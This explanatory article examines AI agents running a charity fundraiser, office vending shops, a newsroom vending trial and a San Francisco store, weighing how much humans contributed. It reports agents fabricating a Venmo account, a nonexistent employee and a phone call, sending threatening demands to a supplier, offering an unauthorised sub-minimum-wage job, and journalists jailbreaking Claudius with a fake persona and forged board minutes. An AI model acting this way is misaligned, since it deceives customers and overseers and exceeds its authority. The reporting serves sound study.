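Many viewers had no interest in the fundraiser. On the first day, 19 minutes after the agents discussed the cost of saving a life, a viewer called PracticalSlug asked o1 to play the word game Wordle. It agreed and guessed "CRADH", which is not a word. People later asked for four-day itineraries for Warsaw, and others got the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content. Claude 3.7 Sonnet programmed versions of the arcade game Arkanoid, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mathematics lessons in Spanish. GPT-4o tried to download a Pokémon emulator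 for someone who was trolling it.

Some distractions worked because they sounded relevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose charity work involved effective altruism, briefly investigated its connection to the video game maker EA Sports. The same agent turned down other requests, including one for Arkanoid and one for controversial tweets, and returned to discussing the fundraiser. Tekofsky judged that the agents "mostly stayed on target" overall. AI Digest still had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned, so part of the staff's help was now protecting the agents from other people.

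The distractions took up the agents' time, but the freedom to interfere was also part of what made the Village fun to watch, and viewers were the main source of donations. In the 2026 fundraiser, when the chat was closed to viewers, the agents raised $510, and Tekofsky gives this closure as one reason for the smaller sum. A viewer who distracted o1 for ten minutes with a word game might also have donated or told a donor about the Village.

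### Where the $1,984 came from

The agents' final notes and the published reports make it possible to follow the total over time.

| Date in 2025 | Total raised | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | $257 to $300 | Digital Watch and Binksmith |
| About 14 April | $355 | GPT-4o's last notes |
| About 15 April | $400 | o1's last notes |
| 23 April | $1,678 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last notes |
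| 9 May | $1,984 | The agents' final appeal |

The figures from the agents' notes are approximate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded a total of $1,678, but its subtotals for the two charities add up to $1,704, and o1 may not have updated its figure on its last day. The final total is more reliable. JustGiving shows $1,481 for Helen Keller International, as the agents reported, and $502.26 for Malaria Consortium, where the agents reported $503. Exchange rates may explain the difference, since donors to the Malaria Consortium page gave in pounds, euros and dollars.

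If the notes are roughly right, nearly two thirds of the money arrived in the eight days or so before 23 April. GPT-4.1 and o3 joined at the start of that period, but the timing is weak evidence that the better models caused the increase, because there were so few donors. Helen Keller International had 17 supporters by the end and Malaria Consortium had nine, with an average of $76 per supporter. One or two generous donors could account for most of the jump.

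Donations had almost stopped by the time of the final appeal. Between 23 April and 9 May, the page for Helen Keller International gained one supporter and $30, and the malaria page gained about $250. The agents' mosquito jokes of 6 May were perhaps their best work on Twitter, but they can't have brought in much money during those weeks.

Tekofsky states that people watching the agents were the main source of donations, and Digital Watch reports the same for the first week. Neither gives a percentage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list four donations to the malaria page, at least three of them probably from people who had been following the agents. One donor gave £100 with the message "Good work, agents!", and another, HorribleSwan, gave €50 and wrote "Good job Claude!". A third gave £20 as ImaginativeLocust, a name of the same type as those in the Village chat, such as PracticalSlug and ConvincingLark.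 The fourth gave $40 and left no message.

The donation pages differed in how much a stranger could learn from them about the fundraisers. The text of the Helen Keller International page names "Claude Sonnet" as the fundraiser and explains vitamin A but never mentions AI, so a stranger could have taken Claude Sonnet for a person. The malaria page introduces "the Agent Village team of AI agents" and invites readers to join a "first-of-its-kind AI-led fundraising initiative". The agents were using their novelty as a reason to give. The page's text does not mention the staff or the viewers.

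### What $8.27 an hour leaves out

A simple way to judge the result is to divide the money by the time the agents worked. Tekofsky gives 60 hours of running time. With four agents, that makes 240 agent-hours:

$1,984 ÷ (60 hours × 4 agents) = $8.27 per agent-hour

The number of hours is uncertain. AI Digest's timeline gives 66 instead of 60, which lowers the result to $7.52. Counting only the time agents were active would raise the result, since GPT-4o was active for only 18 hours over its 12 days in the Village and o1 for 30 hours over 13 days.

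Where the money came from makes a bigger difference. If "main source" means that more than half of the donations came from people watching, then everyone else gave less than $4.14 per agent-hour. That figure is closer to what the agents could have raised as unknown fundraisers, although it still reflects the staff's corrections and replacements and the viewers' ideas. Some donors might also have given to these charities anyway, since GiveWell recommended both and the agents advertised them on a forum whose readers already tend to follow its recommendations.

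The sum also doesn't account for costs. AI Digest's June 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, budgeted $50,000 a year for running language models in the Village and other demonstrations. At that rate, 38 days would cost about $5,200, more than two and a half times what the agents raised. The comparison is rough because the budget also covered other projects and was for the twelve months after the appeal. But it also excludes the wages of AI Digest's three staff members, who built the software and monitored the agents, and the time viewers volunteered.

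The fundraiser therefore lost money, but AI Digest wasn't running it as a business. Its funders were paying to learn how agents behave. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given AI Digest $550,000 the year before, and Kokotajlo later donated $100,000 because he wanted the Village to continue. His gift was about 50 times what the agents collected for the two charities.

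## Spring 2025: Claude runs a shop that Andon Labs staff supply and stock

In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model to take part in the whole charity fundraiser, also ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The fundraising agents worked entirely online and mainly received advice from humans, but the shop needed people to stock its shelves. Andon Labs staff did this and also posed as the wholesalers from whom the model bought its stock. Anthropic explained this arrangement publicly but did not tell the model about it.

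Anthropic nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. The company wanted to learn whether a model could do useful work for days or weeks without people stepping in. Andon Labs had already studied that question in a simulation.

### The simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes Andon Labs' test of agents that run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each task is easy, but doing them all sensibly for months of simulated time is hard.

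Software fills every role that people would have in a real shop. When the agent emails a wholesaler, the language model GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about a real company from the web. A formula calculates how many products customers buy, based on the price, the day of the week and the weather. A second agent has tools for the physical tasks, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash, and the main agent asks it in plain words to do them.

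Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its final net worth (cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later joined the fundraiser, averaged $2,218. A person who did the same job through a chat window for five hours finished with $844. But the model's results were erratic, and its worst was $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, decided the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the agent wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime.

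Human choices about the set-up affected the results even in a shop without people. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items when Backlund and Petersson cut the starting money from $500 to $100.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a 2026 contest between agents with competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

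### The real shop

The shop in Anthropic's office was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers checked out. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the prices on the iPad and write messages it took to be emails. It talked to customers on Slack, the chat program Anthropic's employees use at work. Its instructions, which Anthropic published in part, were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

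Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge, when to restock and how to answer customers, and it could sell items other than snacks and drinks. Andon Labs built the hardware and software, and its employees came to the office to fill the shelves. They charged Claudius by the hour for physical work and answered its questions for free. The published instructions have a placeholder instead of the hourly rate, so readers can't tell how much the labour cost the shop.

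In the fundraiser, people often told the agents how to do their work. Claudius, the agent running the shop, also gave people work by telling them what to order and stock, so Anthropic compares it to a middle manager.

### One order, from request to sale

An Anthropic video, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, explains the process using an imagined order for Swedish candy. The division of labour below draws on both the video and Anthropic's written report.

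| Stage | What Claudius did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read the message | An Anthropic employee asked for Swedish candy on Slack |
| Search | Looked for the candy online and wrote to wholesalers | Andon Labs' staff received the messages |
| Price | Chose a price | The employee agreed to it |
| Purchase | Ordered the candy | Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler |
| Delivery | Asked Andon Labs for physical help | Staff collected the candy, brought it to the office and put it in the machine |
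| Sale | Told the employee that the candy was ready | The employee picked it up and paid |

In the video, a wholesaler ships the candy, but in the report, Andon Labs is the wholesaler. Both descriptions could be true if Andon Labs' staff bought the candy from a real supplier after Claudius ordered it. Claudius probably could not have paid a supplier itself. Even when Anthropic improved Claudius's tools later in 2025, it left out a payment interface so that Claudius would have to check with a person before buying anything.

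Claudius could change the shop's prices by itself, but a person had to obtain all stock and carry it to the shelf. The Decoder, a news site about AI, wrote that Claudius had "full control" of the shop, which is accurate for prices but less so for stock.

Andon Labs seems to have used this position sparingly. Its staff went along with an order for about 40 metal cubes that a cautious manager would have questioned, and Anthropic's report mentions no order that they refused. This was sensible for an experiment about the model's judgement, because researchers would have learned less about Claudius if Andon Labs had limited the shop's losses by turning down every unwise order.

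### What Claudius was not told

Claudius's instructions said it could buy from wholesalers and gave it an email address. They described Andon Labs as a source of paid labour but did not mention that it was also the wholesaler. The email tool could not send real emails; Claudius's messages went through Slack.

Anthropic disclosed all of this in its first report on the shop, in June 2025. Hidden human help usually misleads readers, but here they could find out who the wholesaler was, while the agent was mistaken about it.

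Other accounts describe the arrangement more as a filter. Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?* that Claudius's messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs' staff first, as a precaution. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote in a blog post about the report that people reviewed the emails before they reached the outside world. That suggests some messages reached real suppliers, whereas Anthropic's wording suggests none did. In either case, a person received every message Claudius tried to send to a company.

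The precaution was reasonable, given how agents had treated imaginary suppliers. In one run of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with ever shorter deadlines, eventually demanding $30,926.50 within one second. A real business should not have to receive such messages because of an experiment.

But the disguise also made the shop a weaker test of whether Claude could deal with suppliers. A real wholesaler might ignore a small customer, refuse to sell to an AI or send the wrong goods. Andon Labs wanted the experiment to continue, so it had no reason to do any of these. Anthropic does not explain how Andon Labs set its wholesale prices, which affected the profit or loss on every sale.

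A newer shop removes this difficulty. Reflection AI has put its model Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, again with Andon Labs as its partner. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Andon Labs does not supply this shop, so Beam has to find suppliers and arrange deliveries itself, though people must still approve bank transfers. Andon Labs will record the number and type of human interventions, which Anthropic's report on the first shop omits.

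### How the shop lost money

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month, according to TIME. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

The largest losses began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted cubes too, and Claudius ordered about 40. It quoted prices without researching them and sold most of the cubes for less than they had cost. Lewis-Kraus reports that the cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was worth around $1,000 at the time, it lost about $170 that day, which is most of the month's loss.

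Claudius also passed up a profitable sale. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have made $85 before labour and delivery, about two fifths of what the shop lost over the month.

Claudius raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a type of mandarin from $2.50 to $2.95. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that employees could get the same drink for free from a refrigerator beside the shop.

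Almost anyone could get a discount from Claudius. In the video, an employee recalls persuading Claudius that he was Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and needed a discount code for his followers. After someone used the code on an expensive purchase, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube. Others soon claimed to be influencers too. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave in when customers appealed to fairness, for example by complaining that a colleague had a code and they didn't.

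One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up "99%" of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For a time, according to Anthropic, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up on the payment app Venmo. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that Claudius itself sent money to the invented account. Anthropic's version is more plausible, because the company ran the experiment and does not seem to have given Claudius any way to pay people.

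Claudius did some things well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It refused to sell methamphetamine and medieval weapons. It also made the shop more orderly by taking advance orders for unusual items through a service it called "Custom Concierge", though an employee had suggested the idea. The tungsten cubes, which caused most of the shop's losses, were a customer's idea, so two of the biggest changes to the business began with suggestions from people.

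### Customers who were testing the shop

Anthropic's employees were unusual customers who knew a lot about how language models fail. Anthropic writes that they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and the company later called some of them adversarial testers. Customers asked for drugs and made up influencers for fun, much as some viewers of the AI Village enjoyed trolling.

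This makes the $200 loss a poor guide to how Claudius would have done in an ordinary office. Customers who only wanted lunch would have invented fewer reasons for a discount. They would probably not have offered $100 for a few cans of Irn-Bru either, so the offer Claudius passed up may have been a test or a joke.

The novelty of the shop also created much of the demand. Troy explained that at some point it became funny to order tungsten cubes "from an AI that's controlling a refrigerator". Like the donations from people who had been watching the Village, these purchases came from an audience. Every dollar from a viewer raised the fundraiser's total, but Claudius lost money on each sale below cost, so its losses grew as the joke became more popular.

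Some of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with pranks. An ordinary customer could also have told it about the free Coke Zero, or followed its instructions to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

### Bad decisions or poor tools

A final balance doesn't show which of these failures came from the model and which from how people set it up. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test of agents that run vending machines, makes this point about business simulations in general, and some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. The mistakes at Anthropic's shop can be sorted in roughly the same way.

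Claudius had enough information to make better decisions about the Irn-Bru and the Coke Zero. Customers had told it what it needed to know, and it could have found the cost of the Irn-Bru with a quick web search. Better software might have prompted it to reconsider.

Both Claudius's setup and its own mistakes contributed to the mispricing of the metal cubes. Anthropic later made sure that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item in stock, which implies that it could not always do so before. Without that information, a shopkeeper will sometimes sell at a loss. But Claudius had a search tool and could keep notes, and it quoted prices for the cubes without using either to check the cost.

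The model made up the Venmo account, as nobody had given it those details. People could probably have prevented the mistake easily by putting the correct account in its instructions. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published contains no payment details.

Discounts are the hardest to classify. Anthropic suspects that Claude gave in so readily because the company had trained it to be a helpful assistant. In the video, one employee similarly says that a quality Anthropic generally considers good did not suit this job. Forgetting made the problem worse. Claudius accepted good advice from the employee who objected to the staff discount, but then went back to giving discounts.

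Anthropic thought many of Claude's mistakes very likely came from missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and tools that were easier to use. It proposed better search and software for keeping track of customers. It thought that in the longer term, training could reward a model for sound business decisions, and that general progress in AI would also help. It therefore concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since they would only need to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

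Anthropic sells Claude, so it had an interest in describing the failures as fixable. But the shop did later make a modest profit, after the company improved the model and changed the tools, which supports that claim. Because both changed at the same time, the profit doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

Vending-Bench offers some evidence against relying on more memory to fix these problems. Anthropic hoped that models would get better at handling long histories, but in the simulation GPT-4o mini did worse when Andon Labs let it read more of its own history. GPT-4o mini was a small, early model, and later ones may use a long history better.

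The simulation also gives some evidence that the customers were a large part of the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than Claudius, made money there on average with similar tools. Its simulated customers responded to prices but could not press for discounts or start a craze for tungsten. The comparison is loose because the models, the products and the level of demand all differed, but it suggests that a better stock list alone would probably not have been enough for Claudius.

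### Sarah and the blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

Lewis-Kraus reports that several customers had complained about orders that never arrived, and that Claudius wrote to Andon Labs' management to report an employee's unprofessional tone. Claudius said it had also phoned the main office. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs and co-author of the Vending-Bench paper, replied that Claudius had imagined the call and that the company had no main office. Claudius then insisted that it had visited in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

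In the video, Backlund recalls that Claudius became worried overnight that Andon Labs was responding too slowly, and told him it was moving on to other suppliers. It could not have done so, because its email tool reached nobody outside the experiment without human help.

The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It told one employee that it was standing at the vending machine and would stay until 10:30. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

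The episode ended when Claudius attributed it to April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had altered it as a joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on how Claudius learned the date. According to the written report, Claudius realised what day it was, but in the video someone points it out. If the video is right, a person helped end the confusion, perhaps unintentionally, and the recovery is weaker evidence that Claudius could correct itself.

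Anthropic links the episode only loosely to the disguised set-up. It acknowledges that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of them, including that it was writing on Slack when its instructions mentioned email. But the company says it does not understand what triggered the confusion.

The disguise could have contributed, because an agent that finds one false statement about its situation has some reason to doubt the others, including the statement that it is a digital agent. The instructions also described Claudius as an owner with a name and a home office, which sounds more like a human shopkeeper than a program.

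Confusion about deliveries is another possible cause. Agents in the simulated shop also accused suppliers and appealed to the authorities, and Backlund and Petersson trace most of these breakdowns to misunderstandings about when deliveries would arrive. The dispute with Andon Labs also began with restocking and late orders. Such a misunderstanding could explain why Claudius turned on its partner, but not why it claimed to be wearing a blazer. Anthropic describes a single run and no comparison run in which Claudius received an honest description of the wholesaler and the messaging system.

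## July 2025 to 2026: purchase approvals, a newsroom trial and stores with employees

After the losses of spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the office shop open and rebuilt much of it. Anthropic reported the results on 18 December 2025 as the second phase of Project Vend, though it had made the changes gradually and gives no exact boundary between the phases. Claudius got better tools and two AI colleagues, and the business began to make money. People still approved its purchases, shelved its goods and got it out of trouble.

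### New models, new tools and two AI colleagues

Claudius moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained neither of the newer models specially for shopkeeping, but it rewrote the instructions and added ordinary business software, including a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. The stock list now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and Claudius could use a web browser to compare prices and delivery times. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered unusual items for them.

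The first new colleague was Seymour Cash, an agent that acted as chief executive. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. The second, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. The business also grew from one machine to four, with a second in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

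As the second phase went on, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. In one message, Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and put revenue so far at $2,649.20, against a quarterly target of $15,000, but misstated the remaining gap by $63.55.

### Why the shop did better

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. Claudius had previously tended to promise a low price and quick delivery straight away. After the change, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

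Clothius also helped, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between the two agents. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, as did some tungsten cubes, the item that had cost the shop the most in the spring. The cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser machine and engraved them in-house. Part of the improvement therefore came from equipment that people bought and, presumably, operated.

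The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop money too. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

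Anthropic's employees were also growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so the shop faced less haggling just as its software improved. Anthropic acknowledges that this helped, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the profit to credit to the agents.

### What people still did

Claudius could now research a purchase in detail, but it still had no way to pay, so a person had to approve each one. Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases people turned down, so it's unclear whether this approval was a serious check or a formality.

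Opening in more cities also required more people. Andon Labs kept the shelves and refrigerators stocked, and Anthropic thanks two of its own employees for doing the same in their offices, presumably New York and London. Two other people gave advice on sales. Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both for physical work and for getting out of awkward situations with customers. It describes three of these situations in detail.

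In the first, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed and market prices, which made the deal a bet on the price of onions. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled it.

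The second began when an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone. It backed down and remarked that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. Seymour Cash rarely refused requests, so that approval would have been a weak safeguard.

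The third arose from a vote on what to call the new chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone else claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook the vote on a name for an election and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to give the position back to Seymour Cash.

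The onion contract and the security job were easy to stop, because the agents backed down once somebody explained the problem. But that person had to be reading the conversation and had to know about an obscure law or the local minimum wage. Anthropic's office was full of attentive, well-informed people who enjoyed following the shop. They also caused many of its problems, so agents in an ordinary office might have faced fewer problems but had fewer people to correct them.

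### The newsroom that bankrupted the shop

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal agreed to host a machine run by Claudius. Anthropic wanted to try Claudius on people it did not employ, partly because its own staff had lost interest in tricking it. The reporter Joanna Stern described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator and a touch screen. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and recorded the stock.

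climateerinvest's *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog's copy of the same article, includes the rules on spending. Claudius started with $1,000. In the first version of the trial, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Stern had to approve each purchase. In the second, on Sonnet 4.5, Claudius could place individual orders of up to $80 by itself. That was more freedom than it had in Anthropic's offices.

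Claudius was strict when only a few people were in the chat, and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging altogether, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

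The second version began after about a week, with Seymour Cash in charge. Prices returned to normal for a while. Long then produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the minutes were probably fraudulent, and Seymour Cash demanded confirmation from the supposed board members. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the suspension anyway, and everything was free again.

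Stern writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in debt after its first round of gifts, although the loss given in the headline is "hundreds of dollars". The newsroom returned the PlayStation, and the refund may explain the difference. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that the final debt was about $1,000. Andon Labs ended the trial after three weeks.

Human approval did not prevent these losses. A PlayStation costs far more than $80, so under either version's rules a person should have had to approve the purchase. Stern doesn't describe making that decision, but an approval step protects a business only if the approver wants it to succeed, and she had little reason to refuse. She was testing the agent for an article, and a sensible veto would have spoiled the test. Andon Labs had been similarly permissive about the metal cubes in the spring.

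The forged minutes resemble the vote on "Big Mihir" in that someone talked the agents into accepting a false authority. At Anthropic the project's overseers reversed the result, but Stern mentions nobody who did so in the newsroom. The newsroom agents had suspected the fraud and lacked only a trustworthy person to confirm it. The journalists were also more determined than Anthropic's staff had become, so the lack of intervention only partly explains the different outcome.

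Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as messages and instructions accumulated in its context window. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions available to customers. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had seen. Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

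A later agent, Vendo, coped better with forgery. In 2026 Andon Labs let about 25 of Fortune's editors and reporters test Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that one editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper, using senior colleagues' names, and that Vendo rejected it. But Vendo struggled with the volume of work. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before the event.

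### A store with a lease and a payroll

By then Andon Labs had opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It sells books, candles, games, prints and snacks. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the shop. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) gives the opening date as 10 April, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* gives it as 1 April.

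Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a payment card and told it to make a profit. Andon Labs also obtained the permits, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna did much of the rest, including choosing the name's visual style, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

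Compared with the vending machines, Luna had much more freedom to spend.

| Business | What the agent could buy without asking | Who handled the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's machines, second phase | Nothing | Staff of Andon Labs and Anthropic |
| Newsroom, first version | Nothing | A reporter |
| Newsroom, second version | Single orders of up to $80 | A reporter |
| Andon Market | Stock for the store, with its own card | Employees of the store |

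Accounts differ on how far this freedom went. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. It was replying to sceptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI decisions. Luna gave examples instead, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. But a reporter for the news site SFGate wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" any decision Luna made, in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

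An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but Luna's mistakes support its account about stock. It kept ordering scented candles. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that it also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and put them on sale. Anyone checking orders carefully would probably have questioned the purchase of the covers. People did, however, review Luna's proposed decisions about employees.

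### No human decision-makers, but human workers

Andon Labs says on its Y Combinator page that it aims for organisations "without humans in the loop". Petersson says the stores have no human "decision-makers", but Lichtenberg points out that they still have people in them. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Lichtenberg counts two full-time workers, while SFist and Pirate Wires count three employees, at least one of them part-time.

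The employees do what Luna can't. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles suppliers and prices. The store deliberately limits their help at the till. When SFGate's reporter wanted to buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink, the clerk had to ask Luna by telephone, and Luna mistook the request for a lollipop. The clerk could have made the sale faster alone, so the arrangement served the experiment more than the shop.

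Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. According to Bzh.life, Andon Labs' staff also handle personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift. These protections make an experiment less likely to harm someone, but they also return some of a manager's most consequential decisions to people.

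Luna's decisions could still affect its workers. SFist reports that the two women Luna hired earned $2 an hour less than the one man, a difference Luna attributed to his greater retail experience. Luna also scheduled too few staff for busy weekends at first, then changed the plan after talking to the team.

The employees also made their own decisions. One clerk told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that he almost felt he was running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. When Luna asked him to look for something in the back room, he sometimes ignored the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a stray coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still considered Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it was flexible about time off. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his boss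 was "a damn near non-entity".

"No human decision-makers" is therefore too strong. Andon Labs decided to open a store, chose its location, set its budget and kept the final say over employment. The clerks decided which of Luna's instructions to follow. Luna made most of the other decisions, including those about stock, prices, suppliers and schedules, and so still controlled far more than Claudius had a year earlier.

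The store's own website could give the public the opposite impression. A copy from August 2026 calls Andon Market the city's first "AI-owned boutique" and includes a quotation signed "Luna, Owner", but Andon Labs provided the lease, the money and the employment contracts. During hiring, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one of them remarked that he couldn't see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

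### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

In August 2026 several publications reported that an AI manager had fired a human worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to SFGate, the reasons also included leaving the shop floor during shifts and charging snacks to the store's card.

Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna still suggested only a formal warning at first, and recommended dismissal only after further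 guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna did recommend the dismissal, so the headlines had some basis. But people raised the question, sent Luna back to the policy, guided it from its first answer to a second, approved the second and ended the contract. In the terms used for the other cases, they provided steering, approval and hands. Asking a manager whether an employee is "still a good fit" also hints at the answer. For months Luna had only warned the worker, and it seems unlikely that Luna would have acted soon without the prompt.

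Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the experiment gave no sign that an AI would treat employees more harshly. Luna's leniency resembles Claudius's tendency to give discounts, but Luna also forgot its own policy, which is enough to explain much of the delay.

### What the stores have earned

Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. By late April, the store had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that the store would need to make around $500 a day to break even, and rent alone accounts for $250 of that.

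According to SFGate, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left by mid-September, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because five months of rent come to $37,500, which would leave almost nothing for wages, stock, painters and computing. Andon Labs is probably paying some of the store's costs separately, so the balance displayed in the shop is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

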